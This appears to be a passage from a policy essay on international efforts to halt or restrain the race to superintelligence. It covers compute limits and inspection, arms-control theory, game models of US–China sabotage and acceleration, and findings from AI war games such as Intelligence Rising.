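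The agreement's main limit is on training runs, the computations that produce a model. It would ban any new run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and developers could do smaller ones freely. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, so the ban would cover new models on a scale that companies had already reached by early 2025. People could keep using existing AI.

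To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Governments would look for existing chips using sales records, power consumption, intelligence reports, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. New chips would be easier to track because they come from a concentrated supply chain. Outside a monitored site, nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. That many chips were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

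That cap would allow an unmonitored cluster of up to 16 H100s. At half their rated speed in low-precision arithmetic, these chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. By this rough estimate, the cluster could complete a run that was supposed to need approval, but a run that was banned outright would take far longer.

Inspectors at monitored sites would have to determine whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one. They would need ongoing physical access at first, though tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the checking. Inspectors could miss AI research done by AI agents, because the agents run on an existing model and their chip activity could look like ordinary use until they began to train a successor.

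Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers. The research ban is probably the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, because a few researchers with a better algorithm would not need extra electricity.

The penalties for a breach would start with sanctions, visa bans and export controls, and could end with the coalition disrupting the offending project. Sabotage therefore remains possible under the halt, but as the last step in enforcing agreed rules. Katzke and Futerman expect much less need for force. They think rational states would have no reason to cheat once they had even limited trust in each other, and that a shared fear of war might be enough enforcement.

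The United States and China would be especially hard to punish. They would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement, so either could help judge an accusation that it had cheated. Scher and colleagues partly address this problem by supporting each country's independent monitoring of the other. Each could then reach its own conclusion, but they would still need to settle any dispute over the evidence.

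### What inspectors would give away

Inspection can make a state less secure even if it is complying with an agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage. An inspector who visits a base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

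After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. According to Coe and Vaynman, it wasn't trying to hide banned weapons. But its obstruction meant that inspectors could never fully reassure the world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, whose construction spies could reliably monitor. During the Cold War, most American–Soviet agreements covered weapons that each side could count without entering the other's territory.

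Coe and Vaynman also built a model of the problem. State B can arm in secret, and state A can reward it for not doing so. Write *λ* for the chance that B's attempt succeeds before A can respond, and *τ* for the chance that A detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is what the deal saves the two states by avoiding an arms race or war, *G* is what B would gain from succeeding, and *k* is the cost of trying. If we ignore the discounting of future payoffs, a deal that relies on A's own intelligence is possible when

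[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the largest reward A can offer, multiplied by the chance that B will lose it by cheating. The table uses invented values of 20 for *S*, 50 for *G* and 1 for *k*.

| Chance that cheating succeeds before A can respond | Chance of detection that the deal needs |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 31% |
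| 30% | 57% |
| 40% | 92% |
| 50% | No deal is possible, even with certain detection |

Coe and Vaynman assume that the chance of success in any one period is small, because arming usually takes a long time. A fast intelligence recursion could make this assumption false. If a state could go from a hidden start to superintelligence before its rival could react, even excellent inspections might not save the agreement.

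If A's spies and satellites can't detect violations well enough, B has to let inspectors in. The deal must then also protect B, because A might learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep its promise. In some cases, no level of openness is both enough for A to detect violations and limited enough to keep B safe.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) offers a framework for judging which technologies have this problem, based on how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones and how deeply the armed forces and the economy depend on the technology. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access reveals more when the technology is in wide use.

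Katzke and Futerman use this framework to argue that controls on superintelligence could work even though controls on AI in general could not. A project to build superintelligence would need unusually large clusters of chips, and the economy couldn't yet depend on a system that didn't exist. But Vaynman and Volpe themselves, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear inspectors learn little about a country's conventional forces from visiting a power plant, but inspectors who examined a leading AI model might have to see its algorithms and training data and learn how the government used it.

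The two pairs reach different conclusions partly because Vaynman and Volpe are mainly concerned with AI in weapons and the general-purpose models behind it, while Katzke and Futerman are concerned with a few enormous projects. Scher and colleagues avoid some of the difficulty by proposing a limit on the size of training runs regardless of their purpose, so inspectors don't need to decide whether a run is military.

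The inspectors might still enter a building that handles military work, so Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the largest training clusters away from the chips that the armed forces use. This would protect military secrets, but an inspector could still learn how to damage the site or steal from it. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the approach would also become harder if developers learned to train powerful models on smaller clusters or across many scattered ones.

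### Pledges, a cartel or a halt

Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" that needs much less inspection. The United States and China would formally pledge not to attack each other's AI projects. They would avoid using new AI capabilities to subjugate others, and could work together against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would also gather more intelligence, keep investing in AI and prepare its society for attacks and accidents. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for pledges to solve the problem, but thinks the pledges could be a basis for further measures.

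A pledge not to attack is easier for the leader to accept than for its rival, which would give up its main means of stopping the leader and get no limit on the leader's project in return. The bargain makes sense for the rival if it expects to keep up. Mazarr thinks it will, because he expects progress to be gradual and uneven, and he reports that Chinese experts do not currently foresee a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. If they came to expect one, the pledge would be worth much less to them.

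Parts of his plan also conflict. He wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while hiding and dispersing its own infrastructure. If China did the same, both countries would be harder to monitor, and they would have to rely more on the pledges for reassurance.

Vaynman and Volpe want the leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel". Its members would agree to make military AI look different from civilian AI, for example by adding digital watermarks, using separate hardware, or requiring military systems to explain their decisions in ways people can check. The cartel wouldn't limit how powerful AI could become. Members would audit one another and make compliance a condition of supplying military AI to allies. The model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporters that kept India out of the trade in sensitive nuclear technology until 2008.

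They argue that governments could choose to create these differences even if the technology doesn't provide them. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s both countries had put missiles in hardened underground silos and left space rockets above ground, so outsiders could tell the two apart.

Companies might join for commercial reasons. American chemical firms had reason to take part in the Chemical Weapons Convention because they could lose up to $600 million a year if they were shut out of the markets it regulated. Governments also buy a lot of AI and can set conditions for their suppliers.

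The cartel could make a conventional arms race easier to monitor, but it doesn't directly address a bid for superintelligence. A company could build superintelligence for commercial purposes without using any military hardware. Vaynman and Volpe also write that the cartel can work only if a member can't keep a secret lead for long and can't gain much from one. They assume that the first state to reach AGI would not gain an advantage large enough to eliminate its adversaries. If leaders believed that it would, the cartel would probably fail.

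The halt is the only one of the three that directly limits the development of superintelligence, and it has the largest drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would give up the American lead and many benefits of AI, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaks during inspections and create some openings for authoritarian power. They think humanity faces a greater danger without it. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up after about six months, and that if both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else would probably catch up after a couple of years.

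Writing in November 2025, they believed that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but that the political will did not exist. Barnett and Scher describe a less demanding first step, an "Off Switch", in which governments would build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development before deciding whether to use them. Even people who doubt that AI will escape control might want that option.

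### Preparing for a rival to succeed

Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy, "AGI Rideout", that doesn't depend on an attack or an agreement. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. The aim is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course that takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. They take their inspiration from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

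A state can begin this strategy without trusting anyone or letting inspectors in. The strategy could also make a preventive attack less tempting, because a government that expects to survive its rival's success has less reason to risk a war to prevent it. A trailing state such as China might find the strategy at least as useful as the United States would.

Rideout depends on countermeasures arriving in time, which is plausible if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence. Rideout gives much less protection against loss of control, because a state that can withstand a rival's weapons may still be helpless against a superintelligence that nobody directs. Leaders who mainly fear a hostile government may therefore prefer Rideout, while those who mainly fear the AI will see more value in a halt.

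### Why a leader might refuse

A state that seems close to success has a reason not to negotiate. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* explains that adversaries can gain from cooperation, but each also wants the best possible terms. A leading state that expects to be stronger in six months can expect better terms if it waits. Its rival will be keenest to propose a halt when it is about to lose, so the leading state may dismiss even a sincere offer as an attempt to gain time.

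But as the leader gets closer to superintelligence, it also becomes more likely to be attacked, and it may find its own system harder to control than it expected. In Katzke and Futerman's example, if tests raised the government's estimate of the chance of losing control from 10 percent to 25 percent, above the 20 percent risk from China, the government would choose to stop.

A bargain could also give the leader something in return. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that the United States and China could reassure each other through joint AI development and exchanges of technology. He thinks such rewards work best when the benefits continue as long as both sides behave well. This might appeal to a leader that is unsure of winning, though perhaps not to one that expects to dominate everyone.

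An early agreement would avoid some of this, because governments would be less certain who would win. Scher and colleagues add that verification may become harder as chips spread and their supply chains become less concentrated. They propose a staged agreement that starts with smaller steps. But leaders are less likely to see the need for one while the danger looks distant.

### Whether the promise would last

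The commitment problem is most severe for promises about how a state will use superintelligence. Mueller notes that a state can reassure its rivals by remaining vulnerable to punishment, as long as they believe they could punish it severely enough. Superintelligence might remove that vulnerability.

A promise not to build superintelligence is easier to enforce, because a state's rivals can still respond if it breaks the promise. But the proposed halt would leave many chips in monitored data centres, and a state could expel the inspectors and start training. The agreement would protect the rivals only if they could respond before that training produced a system that gave the state a decisive advantage. Destroying or dismantling some of the chips would give them more time, but would also make the halt more expensive.

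The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three arms-control agreements that states have abandoned, covering intermediate-range missiles, observation flights and conventional forces in Europe. In 2023 Russia also suspended its participation in the transparency arrangements of New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia could still deter each other afterwards because both kept large nuclear arsenals. The end of a superintelligence agreement would be more dangerous if one side could gain a decisive advantage before the other recovered.

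A halt could also end because it had succeeded. If researchers learned how to build superintelligence safely, fear of losing control of it would no longer hold states back, and each might hurry to be first. The parties would then need another agreement on who could build it and how to share control over it.

### Agreement between states that distrust each other

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, doubts that verification solves the problem of trust. NIPP (2026) argues that hostile states will not give up capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. It also complains that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the arms-control process, and keeps honoring agreements its opponents have broken. If this is right, the Chinese government might expect to get away with cheating on an AI agreement even if the Americans caught it.

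Coe and Vaynman's answer to the objection about hostile intentions is that a state doesn't need to trust its rival if monitoring is good enough to detect cheating and respond at once. Cooperation then depends on whether the rival would accept that monitoring. The failure to punish violations is a harder problem. In their model, a state caught cheating loses the benefits of the deal, but a real government may ignore the evidence because it wants to preserve the agreement or avoid a crisis. Setting out the response in advance would make the evidence harder to ignore, but not impossible.

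Distrust can also change. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman found that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control between adversaries possible. Mueller points out that people who predict astonishing progress in AI often assume that relations between Washington and Beijing will stay the same, although both countries will have new leaders in the foreseeable future. But if superintelligence seemed only months away, neither government could count on new leaders arriving in time.

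## Two game models of the US–China race and their opposite pressures

An agreement that can't wait for new leaders has to appeal to those already in office. Two models published by RAND help show when it would. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China choosing between cooperating and sabotaging each other. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) leaves out sabotage and examines whether two countries would speed up their own work at the expense of safety. In both models, rivalry pushes countries towards the hostile choice, while shared danger encourages restraint.

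### When sabotage is the better choice

Root starts with a game that the two countries play once. Their economies grow most if both cooperate, but whatever one country does, the other does better by sabotaging it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Both countries carry out sabotage in Root's game, whereas in the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues it is mainly a threat that nobody has to carry out if it works.

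A country can gain by damaging its rival even when cooperation makes both of them richest, for example if governments care about being ahead as well as about being rich. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this and are not Root's.

Suppose that each economy grows by 10 percent if neither country sabotages the other. Sabotage lowers the saboteur's growth by one percentage point and the victim's by six. Each government values a one-point lead in growth as much as half a point of its own growth. If only the United States commits sabotage, it grows by 9 percent and China by 4. The five-point lead adds 2.5 to the American payoff, for a total of 11.5, and subtracts 2.5 from the Chinese payoff, leaving 1.5. If both commit sabotage, each grows by 3 percent and neither has a lead. The first number in each cell is the American payoff.

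| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 10, 10 | 1.5, 11.5 |
| **US sabotages** | 11.5, 1.5 | 3, 3 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 10 by cooperating and 11.5 by sabotaging. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1.5 by cooperating and 3 by sabotaging. China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and end up with 3.

The result depends on how much the governments value a lead. If they cared only about their own growth, sabotage would lower the saboteur's payoff from 10 to 9, or from 4 to 3, so neither would do it. In this example, sabotage becomes worthwhile once a point of lead is worth more than a fifth of a point of growth.

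Sabotage also has to be effective and do little harm to the saboteur. If retaliation and lost trade took three points from the saboteur instead of one, both countries would do better to cooperate whatever the other did. MAIM's critics doubted that sabotage would do much lasting damage, and that doubt matters here too.

### Wonder weapons, repetition and striking first

Root next adds the possibility of "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry fiercer and less stable.

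Wonder weapons are sudden military breakthroughs that AGI might bring. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) describes how they could overwhelm a country's intelligence systems and cyber defences. In the illustration, they would make a lead more valuable. If a point of lead became worth two points of growth instead of half a point, the gain from sabotage would rise from 1.5 to 9. Under the same change, a country that cooperated while its rival did not would receive a payoff of −6.

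Root also finds that wonder weapons make cooperation harder to sustain in repeated play, which is more surprising because repetition is the textbook solution to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each country cooperates until the other sabotages it, and then sabotages forever. In the original table, a country that sabotages first gains 1.5 once and then loses 7 in every later round, because it gets 3 instead of 10. If governments care equally about every round, cooperation is the better choice when the chance of another round after each one is at least 18 percent. With wonder weapons, that chance has to be at least 56 percent.

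Repetition can fail to sustain cooperation for two reasons. If both countries know which round will be the last, neither can punish cheating in it, so both will cheat. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they will cheat in that round too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier one. Repetition also helps only if the victim can still hurt the cheat later, and the damage from cheating may accumulate. If two countries start level and one grows by 9 percent a year while the other grows by 4, the first will be 26 percent ahead after five years, and the second will have fewer resources for retaliation.

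When either country can strike pre-emptively, waiting too long also becomes dangerous. Suppose that peace is worth 10 to each country, striking first is worth 2 and being struck first is worth −20. Even though both much prefer peace, a country does better to strike first if it sees more than a 27 percent chance that its rival is about to strike. Each knows that the other can make this calculation, so the spiral that Arnold described can start even if neither side expects AI to bring dominance.

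### What a shared danger changes

Finally, Root includes cumulative risks from misuse, misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and the spread of dangerous capabilities. These risks could create conditions for cooperation on non-proliferation.

Suppose, in the invented table, that sabotage drives projects into secrecy and makes developers cut corners, and that the added danger from each country's sabotage lowers both countries' scores by 2 points. Sabotaging a cooperative rival is now worth 9.5, less than the 10 from cooperating. Sabotaging a hostile rival is worth −1, while cooperating with it is worth −0.5. Both countries therefore cooperate without needing to trust each other. Sabotage would remain the better choice if the danger lowered scores by less than 1.5 points, the original gain from sabotage.

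But sabotage might reduce the danger by slowing AI down. If each country's sabotage made both countries 2 points safer, the gain from sabotage would rise from 1.5 to 3.5. Two governments that agree on how dangerous AI is could still draw opposite conclusions if they disagree about whether attacking a data centre makes the world safer.

Cooperation on non-proliferation also leaves much of the rivalry in place. The United States and China could work together to keep AI-designed weapons away from terrorists while each tried to reach superintelligence first. The RAND paper on US–China cooperation argues that neither country can manage the risk of misuse alone, but that cooperation will require deliberate diplomacy.

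### The choice to accelerate

In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives *A*, while the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls below half, to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* when AGI arrives, to account for dangers that include loss of control, misuse and war between great powers.

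The two countries face the same payoffs, so the table gives only what Country 1 can expect:

| | Country 2 stays at baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 stays at baseline** | (*A* + *B*)/2 | *B* + *x*(*A* − *B*) − *c* |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | *A* − *x*(*A* − *B*) − *c* | (*A* + *B*)/2 − *c* |

To solve the game, take Country 2's choice as fixed and compare Country 1's two payoffs. If Country 2 stays at baseline, Country 1 gains by accelerating when

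(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left-hand side is the extra chance of coming first multiplied by the extra value of doing so. If it is greater than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If it is less than *c*, Abraham and colleagues call the game a coordination game. It has the same structure as the assurance game, so it is an equilibrium for both countries to stay at baseline and also for both to accelerate.

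Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first by 20 percentage points, and coming first is worth an extra 60, so the threshold is 0.2 × 60 = 12. The table shows one country's payoffs below and above that threshold.

| Country's choice and its rival's | *c* = 8 | *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both stay at baseline** | 70 | 70 |
| **It accelerates, rival stays at baseline** | 74 | 62 |
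| **It stays at baseline, rival accelerates** | 50 | 38 |
| **Both accelerate** | 62 | 50 |

When *c* is 8, accelerating is better whatever the rival does (74 against 70, and 62 against 50). When *c* is 20, it is better only if the rival also accelerates.

A *c* of 12 could represent a 12 percent chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 100, or a 1.2 percent chance of one with a loss of 1,000. Winning is worth 100 on the same scale. People who agree about the odds of disaster can therefore disagree about which side of the threshold the world is on, because they differ on how bad the disaster would be.

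Crossing the threshold may also change little at first, because restraint still requires trust. With these payoffs, a country does better by holding back only if its confidence that its rival will also hold back is greater than 12/*c*. That minimum is 92 percent if *c* is 13, 60 percent if it is 20 and 20 percent if it is 60.

### What moves the threshold

Changing either the size of the prize or the effect of haste can move the threshold a long way, as in these variations on the same example.

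| Assumption changed | Threshold for *c* |
|---|---|
| None (*A* = 100, *B* = 40, *x* = 0.3) | 12 |
| The loser gets most of the benefits (*B* = 80) | 4 |
| The winner dominates the loser (*B* = −100) | 40 |
| Haste barely affects who wins (*x* = 0.45) | 3 |
| Haste almost decides who wins (*x* = 0.05) | 27 |

The difference between *A* and *B* depends largely on how long a lead lasts. A RAND study of early leads in AGI contrasts the view that rivals will imitate the leader and catch up with the view that the leader could entrench its position permanently. If rivals can catch up, *B* will be close to *A* and a modest risk will be enough to make restraint possible. (Abraham and colleagues assume that *B* is positive, so the case of domination goes beyond their model.)

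Mutual restraint becomes the only equilibrium if haste makes a country less likely to come first. Abraham and colleagues consider this unlikely, though they suggest that accidents caused by rushing could provoke a public backlash and stall a programme. The same thing happens if coming second is better than coming first, for instance because the follower can copy the leader's work cheaply. (They write that the first case typically requires *B* to exceed *A*, but in their formula the two conditions cancel each other out.)

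Otherwise, no cost *c* is large enough to make restraint the only equilibrium. If *c* is 200 and both countries accelerate, each gets −130. A country that slowed down alone would get −142, because its rival would still create the full danger and be more likely to win.

This follows from the assumption that both countries lose *c* whenever either accelerates, even if the slower one develops AGI first. If the danger came only from AGI built by an accelerating country, a careful country could reduce it by winning. In the running example, restraint would then become an equilibrium once *c* rose above about 17, and each country would hold back even if its rival raced once *c* rose above 40. The result therefore depends heavily on whether a careful winner can still prevent disaster.

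*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls cases the "suicide region" when states race towards AGI even though they expect to end up worse off, because going first is less bad than coming second. The paper argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to help because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That objection is good in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a coordination game a pause could work without changing any payoff if it made each country expect the other to hold back.

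The model also has no option to stop. At the baseline pace, both countries continue towards AGI, and one of them gets it without incurring *c*, so *c* measures only the danger added by going faster. A government that expected AGI to be equally disastrous at any speed would set *c* at zero and, in this model, accelerate, even though it might sign a treaty to halt if it had that option.

### Repeated choices until AGI arrives

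Countries can change their pace during the race, so Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the countries earn interim returns from the AI they already have. The game ends when AGI arrives, so a country that cheats successfully in the final round escapes punishment, like the gunslinger who shoots first in Fearon's example.

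*C* is each country's interim return when both stay at baseline, *D* is the return when both accelerate, and *F* is the return to a country that accelerates alone. If countries must choose one pace at the start and keep it, and the first-mover gain is greater than *c*, restraint requires the interim return to be higher when both stay at baseline than when a country accelerates alone (*C* > *F*).

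A "grim trigger" strategy relaxes this requirement. Both countries stay at baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Cancelling the terms common to both sides of Abraham and colleagues' condition, cooperation holds when

*c* + [*p*/(1 − *p*)](*C* − *D*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*)

The left-hand side is what a player loses by cheating, through the shared danger and lower returns in future rounds. The right-hand side is the immediate gain from cheating, which is a better chance of winning if AGI arrives and extra interim returns if it doesn't.

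Suppose that *C* is 5, *D* is 3 and *F* is 6, with the other values as before. With a *c* of 8, the one-off game was a prisoner's dilemma. Countries that chose their pace once and kept it would still race, because *F* is greater than *C*. If they use the grim trigger, they can sustain restraint as long as the chance that AGI arrives in any round is less than two in three. If *c* were only 2, that chance would have to be less than one in three.

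Root finds that repetition makes the rivalry worse, while Abraham and colleagues find that it can support cooperation. These results need not conflict, because they depend on what happens between rounds. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a government that cheats early gains no lasting advantage, so its rival is just as able to punish it in the next round. The model also keeps the chance of superintelligence arriving the same in every round. If that chance rose as the technology improved, future cooperation would become less valuable, and a government that expected restraint to collapse next year would have less reason to maintain it this year.

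In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon add secrecy to the race. Each state first decides how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry. Then, in each round until AGI arrives, the states choose whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. Sytsma and Moon find that fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, but a state tempted to cheat in order to arrive first is deterred only if it expects to be caught. Even reliable detection deters less as AGI seems to get closer, because too little time remains to punish the cheater.

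They recommend that states agree in advance on rewards or penalties to be applied after AGI arrives, based on how each state behaved before then. For example, an honest state might receive a larger share of the economic benefits. This could discourage cheating in the last rounds, but only if the winner could be held to the deal. If AGI gave the winner a decisive advantage, the commitment problem would return.

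### Companies, beliefs and unequal rivals

Both models treat each country as a single player. Abraham and colleagues leave out the tactics of individual companies and assume that governments guide the choice of pace. Sytsma and Moon show that this matters because a government that cannot see what its own companies are doing can't prove that they are complying, even if it sincerely wants restraint. Their proposed remedies include registers of computing power and audits of data centres. They add that whichever rival finds openness harder determines whether restraint is possible, so helping that rival build its oversight could benefit both.

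The assumption that payoffs are known is just as important. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the two countries have the same information and agree about the benefits and dangers. Suppose instead that both put *c* at 20, but the United States thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China puts it at 8. If China did, it would accelerate regardless, so the United States can be at most 50 percent confident that China will hold back. The United States needs more than 60 percent confidence to hold back itself, so it accelerates. Both countries prefer mutual restraint, but the United States' mistaken belief about China's fears prevents it.

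Abraham and colleagues also give the two countries equal chances when they move at the same pace. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and models a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which can race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. Pausing reduces a country's effective capability, but a frontrunner that is far enough ahead may still win.

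The model has four kinds of outcome. When the expected harm from catastrophe is high enough, both countries pause whatever the other does. When it is low, both race, especially if they are nearly level. Between these extremes, either the countries face a coordination game or only the laggard races, because the frontrunner is confident enough to be careful and the laggard sees that caution as a chance to catch up. An American slowdown might therefore reduce the danger from American projects while encouraging China to take more risks.

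Roussel and colleagues also find that a smaller advantage from winning makes a joint pause easier. Moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built also helps, because neither side can be sure that a sprint would succeed. Evidence that superintelligence is close could thus strengthen the fear of losing control while removing a reason for restraint.

They argue that public fear of AI is growing and that a stable moratorium is becoming more likely. Their evidence includes open letters and polls, one of which found that 64 percent of Americans oppose developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, and the model requires both governments to be afraid. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

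### Why the models give no probability

Root's game and Abraham and colleagues' game show which choices are stable for a given set of payoffs. A forecast would also require knowing how likely each set of payoffs is. Nobody has measured how much harm losing control would do or how much Chinese leaders value being ahead, and neither government is likely to reveal its own estimates honestly.

If an analyst knew the threshold in Abraham and colleagues' model was 12 and thought *c* was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 40, the chance of a prisoner's dilemma would be 30 percent. If the analyst instead chose a range from 0 to 20, the chance would be 60 percent, solely because the guess about *c* had changed.

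On the coordination side of the threshold, even perfect knowledge of the payoffs would not be enough to predict which of the two equilibria the countries will reach. That depends on what each side's leaders expect the other to do, and they may form those expectations from past crises, private conversations or the advice of whoever is present.

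## What players do in war games when they fall behind

Players in a war game decide for themselves how to respond to a rival's lead, whereas the game models assume how leaders will respond. The players act as governments or companies in an invented crisis, and a facilitator rules on what their moves achieve. In the AI war game with the longest published record, the losing side attacked in "quite a few games", but the organisers give no exact figure.

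### How Intelligence Rising works

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024, which they describe in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything its members think of, and divides its research effort among the projects on a chart of future AI technologies. Teams can negotiate, but they commit to their moves without seeing anyone else's and can keep some moves secret. The facilitator decides what happens, using dice and each team's scores for soft, military and cyber power.

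The top level of the chart is "radically transformative AI", which means either AGI or a comprehensive set of AI services. The designers expect it to change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. The game therefore ends at about AGI, short of superintelligence. Its last turns still resemble a superintelligence crisis, because the trailing side may believe the leader is about to gain a decisive advantage.

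When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll decides whether it is safe. Several teams often deploy one on the final turn. Each team rolls separately, and a single unsafe system is enough to make the ending bad. If each system had an 80 percent chance of being safe, the chance that all were safe would be 64 percent with two systems and 51 percent with three.

### What the losing side did

The runner-up that attacked was usually a government, American or Chinese, allied with its own country's companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues use "attack" broadly. In their example, China and Tencent launch a cyber operation to halt Alphabet's project, or to steal the technology if the project succeeds. Some games escalated to military conflict, and a few to nuclear weapons. The facilitators report attacks in "quite a few games" but don't count sabotage and open force separately, so it is unclear which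 was more common.

Armed force seldom mattered much before the endgame, and when it did, the conflict was usually over Taiwan. In about a third of the most recent games, China seized the island's main chip factories by force, largely to gain computing power. This set American companies back considerably, but disruptions to the chip supply generally slowed AI progress without stopping it.

Theft was one of the most common events in all the games. Late in a game, one side often led in AI while the other led in cyber power, so the second could steal in one turn what the first had spent the whole game building. This supports the suggestion that a trailing state may prefer stealing a model to sabotaging the project. Losing a lead to theft just before the end often led to further attacks, though it sometimes pushed the two sides to negotiate.

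Agreements to slow down or to develop the technology jointly were rare, and players often broke them. The facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the players had put more work into verification. Usually at least one party cheated, though most parties may have complied. If each of four parties had an 80 percent chance of complying, at least one would cheat in 59 percent of games. Being asked whether they would comply may also have encouraged players to cheat by reminding them that they could.

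Talks that began late usually failed to find terms that suited both states. The best outcomes came when players saw the danger early, built up trust over years of game time and agreed on strict verification. Some players paused before reaching AGI, which often prevented a catastrophe. But no team with a top-level system ready to deploy held it back for safety reasons, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

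The facilitators came to think it was especially important to promise that democratic and authoritarian governments would both keep their autonomy, whichever side won. Without that promise, the runner-up could see the leader's deployment as a threat to its existence and feel justified in attacking. China also sometimes responded with force, partly out of fear of an accident, when two American companies raced each other and neglected safety.

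Gruetzemacher and colleagues recognise that a promise of autonomy faces the commitment problem. They suggest that the winner would have to build safeguards for its rivals into the AI and let the rivals check the work. This would require unprecedented cooperation on each state's most sensitive technology.

### Relying on the facilitators' memories

These findings come largely from the recollections of three facilitators, who filled in a form describing what happened for only 17 of the 43 games. For the published analysis, each reread the forms for the games he had run and listed his conclusions. The three then sorted their lists into themes in a session led by a colleague who had not run any of the games. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent observers, because all three had helped design the game and had compared notes for years.

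Forms are missing for 26 of the 43 games, and those games could greatly change the estimate of how often the runner-up attacked. In a hypothetical case where it attacked in eight of the 17 games with forms, the rate over all 43 could be anywhere from 19 percent (no attacks in the other 26) to 79 percent (attacks in all of them).

The games also predate today's AI models. The designers made AI advance faster in the games than they expected it to in reality, so that players would take rapid change seriously, and later found that the faster pace was more accurate. Their choice of companies proved less accurate, because the start-ups that later produced some of the best AI systems appear only as outside shocks, if at all.

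### American officials facing a Chinese lead

RAND has run a separate series of exercises called "Day After AGI". The players act as senior American officials advising the president during a crisis. China's actions follow a script.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a war game. Players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learn that a leading American company claims to have reached AGI already and wants government support.

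The players' responses depended on what they believed about AGI. Those who thought the first country to get it would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about dangers to humanity recommended speeding up American AI or countering China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Many players also wanted investment in AI and looser energy regulations, which are ways to race harder without attacking anyone.

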